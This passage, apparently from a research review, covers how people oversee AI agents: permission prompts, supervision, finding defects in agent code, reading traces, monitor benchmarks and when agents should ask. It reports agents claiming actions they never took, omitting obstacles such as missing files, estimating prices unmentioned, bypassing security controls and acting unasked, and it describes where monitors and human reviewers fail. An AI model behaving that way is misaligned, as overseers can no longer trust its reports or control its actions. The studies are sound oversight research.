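*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 publications on a similar problem, searching images for something like a weapon in luggage or a tumour in a scan. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and in some experiments rarity alone raised that share from 10% to 30% or 40%. The combined results showed no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other objects, but people wanted much stronger evidence before reporting one. A reviewer who has approved forty harmless commands may likewise need a much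 clearer sign of danger before refusing the next.

A higher bar for refusal seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, though the tasks were too different to settle the question. Signal detection theory, the framework Caruso and colleagues use, distinguishes between sensitivity, the ability to tell good from bad, and the criterion, how much evidence a person wants before acting. Its standard model treats the evidence for good and bad actions as two overlapping bell curves, which allows a rough estimate. Yan's participants refused about 60% of overreach and 6% of necessary actions. If they kept the same ability but became reluctant enough to refuse only 3% of harmless actions, which is about how often Claude Code users refuse prompts, they would still stop about 47% of the overreach. That figure would fall to 13.6% only if they refused about one harmless action in 550.

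Yan's own results support this. Under automated review, overreach made up seven of the ten prompts people saw, a much higher share than when people approved each action, yet people blocked no more of it. Rarity also had a stronger effect in image searches when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Someone approving commands seldom finds out, so rarity may matter less there.

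Another difference is that Yan's participants were only supervising when the prompt appeared, while Anthropic's testers were in the middle of a coding task. *Organizational science and cybersecurity* notes that people often disregard security warnings that interrupt other mental work. Yan's participants had also just answered questions about whether an assistant should buy unrequested extras, post about them publicly or read their private messages. Those questions may have made them more alert to the actions they were about to see.

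None of these studies tested rarity, interruption and advance warning separately in permission prompts, so the relative importance of the three is unknown. The evidence on prompt wording is more direct. Yan's prompts were in plain language and gave the amount or recipient, but a coding agent's prompt often shows only a command.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, showed an agent's requests to 80 volunteers. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from the full invoice records.

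With an ordinary prompt that briefly described the action, people approved 55% of the forbidden requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps lowered it to 33%. Approval was lowest, at 24%, when the prompt presented the same facts but stated the consequence outright, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice records.

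Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The further gain from stating the consequence was uncertain, with only 20 people using each version, and it disappeared for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. With the better prompts, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and approvals of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%. People can spend half a minute on a decision a few times a day but not on every command in a long coding session, so better prompts also require a way to decide when asking is worth the interruption.

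Approval can fail even when violations are common. Half the requests were forbidden, and people using the ordinary prompt stopped only 45% of those. Hossain and colleagues still expect habituation to become the main risk once violations are rare, and say that future studies should vary how often they occur.

### Watching an agent at work

People can also watch an agent as it works and step in when something looks wrong. This could help on websites that use dark patterns, which are designs, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing data with advertisers, that manipulate visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make.

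In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 such designs on 22 people. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, on eight others. To supervise it, participants watched recordings, which they could pause to consider an action or skip to reject it.

Supervised agents generally did better than people working alone. When a harmful box had to be unticked, 33% of people working alone avoided the problem, compared with 80% of those supervising an agent. For questions with confusing wording, avoidance rose from 45% to 82%. The paper counts 14 of the 16 designs as improvements, but in four of those everyone avoided the trick either way, so ten improved and two got worse. In the worse of those two, people had to notice that they could continue without creating an account, and avoidance fell from 40% to 25%. Only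 about a dozen people saw each design in each condition, so one or two people could account for each decline.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the supervisors. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 designs by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, where the person's decision mattered most, the rate of avoidance under supervision ranged from 25% to 82%. People also avoided some designs without recognising them, because they stopped the task whenever the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions.

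Supervising the agent narrowed people's attention to whatever it had selected. One participant said of the other products on a page, "I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing no manipulation 66% of the time when supervising and 59% of the time when working alone. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight people described switching between the two and often missing an action as they did so. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the website.

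Participants also felt less in control. They almost always checked Operator's work when it prompted them to, for example before placing an order. But by then it had already chosen the product, and several people wanted a prompt before that choice, when there were still several good options.

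## Can people find the mistakes in an agent's finished work?

Many people don't follow an agent while it works. The developers in the Microsoft interviews mostly checked the whole product afterwards, when nothing was interrupting them. In experiments, people still accepted a large share of the faulty work, although mistakes should be easier to find in this kind of review than when a permission prompt interrupts another task.

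### Code that passes its checks

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent to write six short Python functions, such as one that adds up what each member of a club owes. Six participants rated themselves as beginners in Python, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced.

The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In two of the tasks, its code was correct. In two others, the code failed an automatic check, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a written requirement but still passed the check. Participants had to pass the check before they could move on, and the instructions warned them that it covered only basic functionality.

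The visible failures caused little trouble, which isn't surprising when a comment names the problem and nobody can continue without fixing it. Silent defects were much harder. People fixed only 28 of the 71 for which the study has results, or 39%, and the rate depended heavily on the defect:

| What the code should do | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Add up what each member owes | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |
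| Merge duplicate class tags | Ends up treating "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps the request listed first for each member, even if another was made earlier | 5 of 11 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Lists a member in only one class, even if they attended several | 3 of 12 |
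| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 |

The average could easily have been 20% or 60% with a different set of defects. But people's confidence hardly varied between tasks, averaging from 3.8 to 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### One defect from request to acceptance

The billing task shows how a defect gets through. The function has to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The participant asks the agent for it, and the agent writes the code straight into the file. The code ignores refunds, treating them like cancelled charges. If a member pays $40 for a class and gets a full refund, the total should be zero, but the code returns $40.

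The participant then runs the required check, and it passes. Some people stopped looking for mistakes at about that point. One said of the test cases and the check that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

A more careful participant might rerun the example from the task description or ask the agent to check its code, but neither would necessarily reveal the problem. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge reveals nothing, because the code handles cancellations correctly. The participant has to test a charge with a matching refund, or read the code closely enough to see what happens to refunds. They then have to realise that $40 is wrong, correct the code and rerun the test.

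Nine of the twelve people who got this version of the task fixed the defect. It was probably the easiest because the description mentions refunds, so a refund is an obvious thing to test. In the task about overlapping classes, the defect was a "less than or equal to" sign that should have been a "less than" sign. To expose it, a person has to think of two classes where one starts exactly when the other ends, an idea the description is less likely to prompt.

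### Where the checking broke down

People rarely skipped checking altogether. Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 cases, and in 65 the participant did something beyond the required check. In 23 cases this was only a generic step, such as rerunning an existing example. In 40, people tested something specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence that could have exposed the defect.

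In five of those 35 cases, the participant had the evidence on the screen but didn't recognise the defect. In another four, they recognised it but failed to fix it. The other 26 ended in successful repairs, and people made two more repairs by other routes. Of the 43 failures in total, 34 happened because the person never produced any evidence of the defect.

When people ask the agent to check its own code, they hand over the judgement they are supposed to contribute. One participant copied the instructions into the prompt and asked the agent to handle edge cases (unusual inputs). That can work, but someone who doesn't know which cases the agent considered can't tell which ones it missed.

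People's confidence was almost no help in telling good work from bad. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. People who generally rated themselves higher weren't more thorough than people who rated themselves lower, so a manager couldn't use these ratings to choose between two reviewers.

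Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that another five minutes of checking would have helped. Participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they caught the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Data from eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch didn't reliably distinguish the careful reviews from the careless ones.

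More skilled programmers seemed to fix more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups were tiny. If relying on agents makes people worse at programming, it may also make them worse at checking the agents' work. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

### Do people become more careful after a failure?

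After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions were actually correct. They then did three more, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. About 91% went beyond the required check in both rounds, so they weren't checking more often. But they more often tested the right thing and were better at recognising a wrong result.

This experiment can't establish that a little feedback nearly doubles the detection rate. One participant who had failed a task said it "made me think there might be a trap in the questions", and people who know that researchers are planting traps will look for them. The participants had also had some practice by then. Besides, few people at work get a prompt and accurate list of the mistakes they missed.

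The study also looked at what people did after the agent had visibly failed. When the very next task contained a silent defect, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When they did one task with correct code in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1%). Dissanayake and colleagues cautiously suggest that a failure makes people alert, but that the effect fades after a single success. Similarly, a person in their preliminary interviews said that discovering an AI system had cited an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

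The 9.1% comes from only six people, and it is too low to be explained by alertness wearing off. In that case, participants should have returned to their usual detection rate, and they fixed about 40% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. Either one success made people much less careful than they were at the start, or much of the difference is due to chance. Overall, participants did almost equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure.

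These rates should not be applied directly to ordinary work. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that more serious work would have got more checking. Developers may also know their own projects much better than these participants knew the exercises.

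### What a log of the agent's steps hides

A programmer can at least run an agent's code, but someone who has an agent look up prices or compare products often has only its answer and its trace to go on, unless they repeat the search. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people can use such traces. All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser. Each had twelve participants who worked at a large technology company and had some familiarity with agents.

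In the initial study, participants saw Magentic-UI's normal display, which listed the agent's plan and every action with a reason, summarised groups of actions, and showed screenshots of the websites. They ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

Ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, which affects the price, and only two people noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although there were only two.

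One reason for these misses is the amount of text. Nine of the twelve participants complained that the traces were verbose, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. An invented price is one line among dozens and looks like the others. A summary is quicker to read but may leave out that line.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then made three shorter displays by hand and tested them with twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before. This time the agent had already finished, and participants only had to judge its answer. They could still open the full trace.

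- **Flowchart:** boxes showed the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation:** a short text explained the answer, with links to screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist showed which requirements the answer met, followed by a list of assumptions that the agent had made.

Participants gave an acceptable verdict on 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citation display and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants spent almost nine minutes per answer with the specification, compared with about six and a half with the other two.

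Still, the participants' explanations suggest why a flowchart can mislead. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical, so I would believe it". But an agent can open the right page and copy the wrong price, and the flowchart will look the same as if the price were right.

A list of actions also has no entry for something the agent failed to do. One task in the initial study was to find every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. In most of the wrong attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the examples in the appetiser section. A person could notice this from the log only if they knew the section existed.

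### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red X if the evidence contradicted it. A list of assumptions appeared below the requirements. Clicking any of these took the user to the relevant step or screenshot, with the important part highlighted.

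Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the standard display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The paper reports percentages and averages, from which it is possible to work out the counts in this table:

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
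| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display didn't help people catch any more wrong answers. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the standard display. People who caught an error caught it about 40 seconds sooner with the new display, but those who missed one were more certain that nothing was wrong.

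The green check marks may be part of the reason. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so if that account wrongly listed a requirement as met, the requirement got a green check mark. The links made it quicker to find the support for each claim, but the claims still came from the agent. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. If an agent correctly multiplies the wrong ticket price by four, checking the multiplication won't reveal the wrong price and makes the answer look more reliable.

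The study was too small to rule out that such a display improves accuracy. The confidence interval ranged from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the increase in misplaced confidence was barely distinguishable from zero. Participants could also use the web, and many redid the task themselves, which would have made the two displays look more alike than in everyday use, when few people would go to that trouble. Several participants said they wanted something quicker for daily life.

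### Are the worst mistakes the hardest to notice?

Studies that use planted defects or test questions can't show which mistakes people meet in their own work. To find out, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents and related tools. They looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way the user hadn't expected, so they left out posts where the agent wasn't capable enough. A language model found 4,367 posts that described at least one such failure, and the researchers sorted the failures into 23 types.

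The most common complaint, at 15% of the failures, was that the agent kept running without making progress. The next most common were that it ignored an explicit instruction (13%), departed from the expected course or an agreed plan (12%) and reported actions it had never taken (10%). For example, one user's agent reported that it had updated 15 files, but the user later discovered that it had missed one.

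These are shares of complaints, so they may differ a lot from how often the failures happen. Most of the posts came from programmers and hobbyists, and people can't report failures they didn't notice. In their later study of 73 users, the number of participants who had experienced a failure did not correlate with how common it was in the Reddit posts.

When rating scenarios, the same users generally judged more serious failures harder to notice. The correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61 across the 23 types. The failures they judged hard to notice included bypassing security controls, which they rated 4.2 out of 5 for seriousness, and taking a consequential step without asking. They were much less worried about an agent that asked for permission too often or stopped too early.

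People may rate failures that are harder to notice as more serious because they can stop a failure they see before it does much damage. But a failure may also seem more serious simply because it sounds hidden. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who had only imagined it. Experience may have reassured them, or people who suffered the failure without noticing may have answered that it had never happened to them. Either way, the ratings are a good reason to test whether people can detect these failures specifically.

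Some participants had already changed how they check the agent's work. One had stopped trusting the agent's summary of what it changed and always compared the old and new versions of the files before accepting the changes.

### What the agent's report leaves out

A reader can check a statement in an agent's report against the files or the shopping cart, but an omission is harder to detect because there is no statement to check. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. In two other tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under the name "blocker deception".

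Suppose a manager asks for a report on a year's sales, and the file for the third quarter is missing. If the agent estimates the missing figures and says so, the manager can decide whether an estimate is good enough. If the agent doesn't say so, the manager sees figures for all four quarters and has no reason to look further. Users of the agent that made up a youth price for the aquarium were in much the same position, except that they had a trace to search.

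OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. But they don't help the manager judge a particular report, because a report that mentions no obstacles looks the same whether there were none or the model didn't follow the instructions.

A second model could read the whole record and point out what the user should know. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test for such monitors called AgentMonBench. It has three parts, each with 100 examples from programming:

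- **Missing requirements:** the researchers deleted a few rules from a program's documentation, and the monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the documentation no longer covers.
- **Silent changes:** the researchers changed five documented behaviours in a program without causing any existing test to fail, and the monitor has to find them. For example, the program might count an answer as correct if its meaning is similar, when the documentation requires an exact match.
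- **Real sessions:** the monitor reads a conversation between a user and a coding agent up to the point where the user objected to something. It has to identify the decision that needed the user's attention.

The eight models the researchers tried as monitors were far from reliable. They scored between 0.13 and 0.69 out of 1 for understanding the silent changes, and the best score for identifying the right decision in real sessions was 0.51. The researchers also developed a way of organising the record that groups each request with its actions and replies. This improved most of the scores, but the best one for real sessions rose only to 0.52.

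A monitor can also raise too many alarms. In a separate test, half of the sessions contained a decision worth raising. GPT-5.6 Luna, working from the raw record, flagged 90% of those sessions and 88% of the others, which makes its alarms almost worthless. GLM-5.3, working from the organised record, did much better, flagging 54% and 16%. But if only one session in ten contained such a decision, nearly three out of four of its alarms would still be false. Users could learn to dismiss them, as they do with permission prompts.

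Sun and colleagues also built their method into Codex and tried it on five research tasks adapted from documented problems. In one, data meant for checking a model had leaked into its training data, so the model's score improved for the wrong reason. In another, a test of a connection to an outside service passed because the software reused a stored response and never contacted the service. Codex disclosed the key problem in all five tasks with the added review and in none without it. The result is promising, but the researchers ran each version only once per task, and the tasks were built around the kinds of problem the review was designed to look for.

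### Designs worth testing

The most direct way to address the silent defects is to tell people what a passed check covers. In the billing task, a line such as "no test includes a refund" would have shown people what evidence was missing. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that systems should highlight untested requirements and help people build tests for them. They didn't try this, so nobody knows whether people would write the missing test or read the warning and move on. The system would also need to identify untested requirements reliably, and some people would still misread the result, as five did in the experiment.

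A report could also begin with the agent's assumptions and whatever it failed to find. "I couldn't find the youth price, so I estimated it" is a more useful opening to the aquarium answer than a list of forty steps in order. Participants in the trace studies liked the lists of assumptions and sometimes used them to find errors. But the only controlled comparison tested the lists together with the check marks, links and highlighting, so it can't show which parts helped and which did harm. A better test would compare the list of assumptions alone with a version that has check marks, and would have something other than the agent decide whether each requirement was met. The researchers also prepared the lists by hand, and an automated system would make mistakes.

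Mittal and colleagues recommend supporting the agent's report with evidence that the system itself records, such as screenshots or short video replays. For example, a screenshot of a cart with two items would contradict a log that lists three. But people in the trace studies already had screenshots and often didn't look at every one. Recorded evidence probably needs to appear next to the claim it supports or contradicts. This placement should be tested on reports where some of the agent's claims are false.

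Monitors that pick out a few important decisions would save reviewers the most reading. So far, the evidence for them is about whether models can find those decisions. AgentMonBench didn't test whether people who receive the alerts catch more mistakes, or how many false alarms they will put up with before they stop reading the alerts.

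## When should an agent act, ask or hand back control?

Every question an agent asks takes some of the user's attention, and people who get too many questions stop reading them. The agent therefore needs a way to decide when a question is worth asking. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) illustrates the best-known rule for this with LookOut, a program that read messages in Microsoft Outlook and offered to put meetings in the user's calendar.

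### Comparing three options

When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether they wanted one, or do nothing. Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

Suppose an agent tidying a shared folder has to decide whether to delete an old file, and p is the probability that the user wants it gone. In this example, with invented numbers, deleting the file gains 10 points if the user wants it gone and loses 90 if they don't. Asking loses 1 point, and doing nothing scores 0.

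If the agent deletes the file without asking, the expected value is 10p − 90(1 − p), or 100p − 90. If it asks and the user always answers correctly, only a wanted deletion goes ahead, so the expected value is 10p − 1. The thresholds are the points where two options are equally good:

- Asking is better than doing nothing when 10p − 1 > 0, so when p is above 0.10.
- Acting is better than asking when 100p − 90 > 10p − 1. This simplifies to 90p > 89, so p must be above about 0.99.

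If the reviewer is perfect, the agent should ask whenever p is between 0.10 and about 0.99, which covers nearly every case of real uncertainty.

### When the user approves too much

Real users make mistakes. Suppose the user approves every wanted deletion but stops only 13.6% of the unwanted ones, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment. The other 86.4% go ahead and cost 90 each. The expected value of asking becomes 10p − 0.864 × 90 × (1 − p) − 1, which works out to 87.76p − 78.76. The thresholds change as follows:

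- Asking is better than doing nothing when 87.76p > 78.76, so when p is above about 0.90.
- Acting is better than asking when 100p − 90 > 87.76p − 78.76. This simplifies to 12.24p > 11.24, so p must be above about 0.92.

Asking is now the best option only between about 0.90 and 0.92. Below that range, the agent should leave the file alone, because a user who was asked would probably approve even a bad deletion. Above it, asking would prevent too little damage to justify the interruption.

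The 13.6% comes from a single experiment with coding commands, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Unwanted actions the user stops | Do nothing if p is below | Ask if p is between | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 60% (about the rate for action-by-action approval in Yan's experiment) | 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 13.6% | 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.92 | 0.92 |

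Horvitz's paper doesn't model wrong answers, but its framework can easily include them as a lower value for asking when the user doesn't want the action.

An agent can therefore prevent more mistakes by asking only about doubtful actions than by asking about every action. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 900 are routine and 100 are doubtful. If each routine action has a 99% chance of being wanted and each doubtful one has an 85% chance, an average of 24 actions will be unwanted, 9 of them routine and 15 doubtful. If the agent asks about all 1,000 and the user stops 13.6% of the unwanted ones, the questions prevent about 3 mistakes. If it asks only about the doubtful actions and the user stops 60% of the unwanted ones, the questions prevent 9.

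None of the approval experiments tested this trade-off directly, and a shorter list of questions may not raise the user's catch rate that far. But in this example, asking only about the doubtful actions still prevents more mistakes as long as the user catches more than 22% of the bad ones among them. For this to work, the agent has to identify which actions are doubtful.

### What should move the threshold?

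Asking the user about an action the agent might otherwise take is worthwhile if the damage this is likely to prevent outweighs the burden of asking. That damage depends on how likely the action is to be unwanted, how much harm it would do, and how often the user would stop it if asked.

A mistake does less harm if it can be undone. If the user can restore the file from the trash, the harm from a wrong deletion might be 5 instead of 90. The agent should then act without asking once p is above 0.80, even if the reviewer is perfect.

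Higher stakes raise the confidence an agent needs before it acts without asking. If the loss from a wrong deletion is 900 and a perfect reviewer is available, the agent needs to be 99.9% sure. If the reviewer stops only 13.6% of bad actions, asking is best only when the agent is between about 98.9% and 99.2% sure. Below that range, it should leave the decision to the user.

An ambiguous request should make an agent less confident that it knows what the user wants. "Clean up this folder" might mean deleting old files or sorting them into subfolders, so an agent with only this request to go on shouldn't be confident that the user wants anything deleted.

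The threshold for acting also depends on the user's situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold, and that failing to help does more harm when someone is in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut waited before offering help, longer for long messages, and withdrew its question if the user didn't reply. Sometimes it did less instead of asking. If it couldn't work out a meeting's time, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user do the rest. Similarly, an agent unsure whether to delete a file could move it to an archive folder.

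*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of cost-benefit reasoning to current agents that offer help without being asked. Many agents use simpler rules. Magentic-UI, the Microsoft research agent from the trace studies, decides mainly by whether an action can be undone. Its developers label each type of action in advance as always, never or sometimes irreversible (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). The agent asks before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but scrolls without asking. Clicking a button may or may not be reversible, so a language model judges each click.

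The twelve people who tried the system mostly agreed with this principle, but not always with how the agent applied it. They wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Half of them saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, which they could easily undo.

### Regretting an email that went out as requested

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied how people react when an agent sends an email without checking first. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails, for five everyday tasks. The students rated each task on several scales from 1 to 5.

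The students' wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for writing and sending an email to a professor, and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. Trust was lowest for the email, at 3.10. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 wanted a preview.

Pochampally and colleagues see this as delegation regret, because most students thought the email was adequate or good. It is an odd example of overstepped authority, because sending the email was part of the task. One student admitted telling the agent to send it, but still expected the agent to pause first because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". The students had authorised an email, but not its exact wording. An agent applying Horvitz's rule would have to estimate the probability that the user wants this exact message sent, which is lower than the probability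 that they want any message sent.

OpenClaw overstepped more clearly when the students asked for a two-day schedule. Along with its answer, it saved a file to the computer, which surprised eight of them. The file did no harm, but they hadn't asked for it, and one complained that the agent hadn't mentioned it.

High stakes alone didn't make students want more control. In the most consequential task, the agent had to find the right version of a final assignment and check that nothing was missing. Trust averaged 3.80, and students wanted the agent to ask first less than in any other task. The agent only identified the file, so students could check it before submitting anything.

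Pochampally and colleagues conclude that whether an action is both irreversible and visible to others seems to matter more than how high the stakes are, though they acknowledge that the tasks also differed in other ways. Everyone did the tasks in the same order and used the same agent, which happened to send emails without a preview. The email also had the lowest success rating, 3.70, so some of the dissatisfaction may have been about its contents. But the students knew it was going to a test account, and they would probably have objected more strongly if a real professor had received it.

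### Do agents notice when something is missing?

Horvitz's rule works only if the agent's estimate of p is reasonably accurate. LookOut estimated p with a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages. An agent built on a language model usually has to recognise for itself when a request leaves out something important.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether coding agents can do this. They had a language model write vague summaries of 500 real reports of problems in Python software, leaving out details such as error messages and code. Another model played the user and answered the agents' questions using the full report.

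Without any instruction to ask questions, the agents almost never did. In a separate test, the researchers gave the agents a random mix of full reports and vague summaries. A neutral instruction said that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one said that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each agent failed to ask about a vague summary, and how often it asked needlessly about a full report:

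| Model | Failed to ask, neutral | Failed to ask, strong | Asked needlessly, neutral | Asked needlessly, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds with the strong instruction. Llama asked about nearly everything, whether or not the report was clear. DeepSeek asked less when the instruction encouraged questions more strongly, which is hard to explain. Telling an agent to ask more questions can therefore change how often it asks without making it better at recognising when it should.

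In another part of the study, the researchers required the agents to ask about the vague summaries, and all six solved significantly more problems than they did without asking. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate after asking was 89% of its rate with the full reports, and Llama's was 54%.

The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per task and learned almost as much as Qwen did with six. DeepSeek often asked about technical details that the person reporting the problem wouldn't know.

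These models are now old, and current ones may do much better. But a more capable model won't necessarily ask good questions. Qwen was about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at solving fully described problems, yet it never asked anything unless the researchers made it. The test was also easier than real work, because many of the summaries were obviously vague and asking had almost no downside, since the simulated user never got tired of answering.

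Sun and colleagues describe two newer tests of the same kind: Edwards and Schuster's *Ask or Assume* (2026), which also studies how coding agents recognise gaps and seek clarification, and KnowU-Bench, which examines whether agents hold back after a user has refused something. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask for help at the right times, and *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) evaluates clarifying questions across whole software projects.

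### Agreeing on a plan first

An agent can also raise many questions at once by showing the user a plan before it starts. During co-planning in Magentic-UI, the agent asks about the user's request if it seems unclear, then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in a message or request a new plan. The agent starts only when the user accepts the plan, and if it later needs a new one, the user has to approve that too.

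For example, if someone asks the agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, it might show them a plan to search Amazon. If they know that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger, they can change that step in a few seconds. Without the plan, they might not notice the mistake until the agent was about to pay for the wrong charger.

In the study of Magentic-UI, seven of the twelve participants edited plans to add their own preferences. Several wanted the agent to ask more questions when a request was vague, such as what their budget was before it recommended restaurants. Two preferred to get these questions all at once rather than throughout the task. But nobody can anticipate every decision at the start. Most participants also changed the plan while the agent was running, and three complained that it ignored their changes.

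### Does planning together lead to well-placed trust?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people who have worked on an agent's plan are better at judging whether to trust it. The study used 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. Each person went through six simulated tasks, such as setting an alarm or paying a credit card bill, three with a good plan and three with a flawed one. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both, and some could do neither.

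The researchers counted a person's judgement as correct if they trusted a plan with top marks for quality or distrusted any other plan. By this measure, people were right about half the time in all four groups. They mostly trusted whatever plan they saw. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed one.

Editing did help with one flawed plan. The plan put two currency exchanges in a single step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed an exchange unless someone split the step. When people could edit the plan, 10% to 13% of attempts succeeded, compared with none when they couldn't. But editing made the good plans worse. In the alarm task, among people who couldn't correct the agent's actions, the success rate was 95% without plan editing and 75% with it.

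The measure of trust in plans has a serious weakness, because a plan's score didn't reliably predict the result. The credit card payment plan was rated as flawed, yet the agent completed the task correctly 78% of the time without any human involvement. The plan for a trip to Japan got the top score, but the agent usually chose an unsuitable itinerary and succeeded only 6% of the time. Someone who trusted the first plan and distrusted the second would have been right about the likely results but scored as wrong on this measure. However, He and colleagues also compared people's trust in the execution with the result, and human involvement made no significant difference there either.

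Correcting the agent's actions helped more with the trip, raising the success rate from 6% to 23% when people couldn't edit the plan. Most people still missed that the itinerary didn't match the request. Taking part in planning also made the work more mentally demanding and lowered people's confidence in the plan.

The experiment is a poor test of co-planning's main strength, which is letting people add preferences and knowledge that the agent lacks. Participants worked on requests that the researchers had chosen, so they had nothing of this kind to add and could only look for mistakes, some of which depended on the rules of unfamiliar software. Someone planning their own trip can tell the agent that they hate early flights. That is a good reason to show people a plan, but they may still miss a step that won't work.

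### Taking over partway through

Some steps are better left to the person. In Magentic-UI, the user can pause the agent at any time, use its browser directly and then let it continue. Someone booking a shuttle to work might choose a different seat and then hand the browser back. The agent can also pass a step to the user, such as entering payment details or solving a CAPTCHA.

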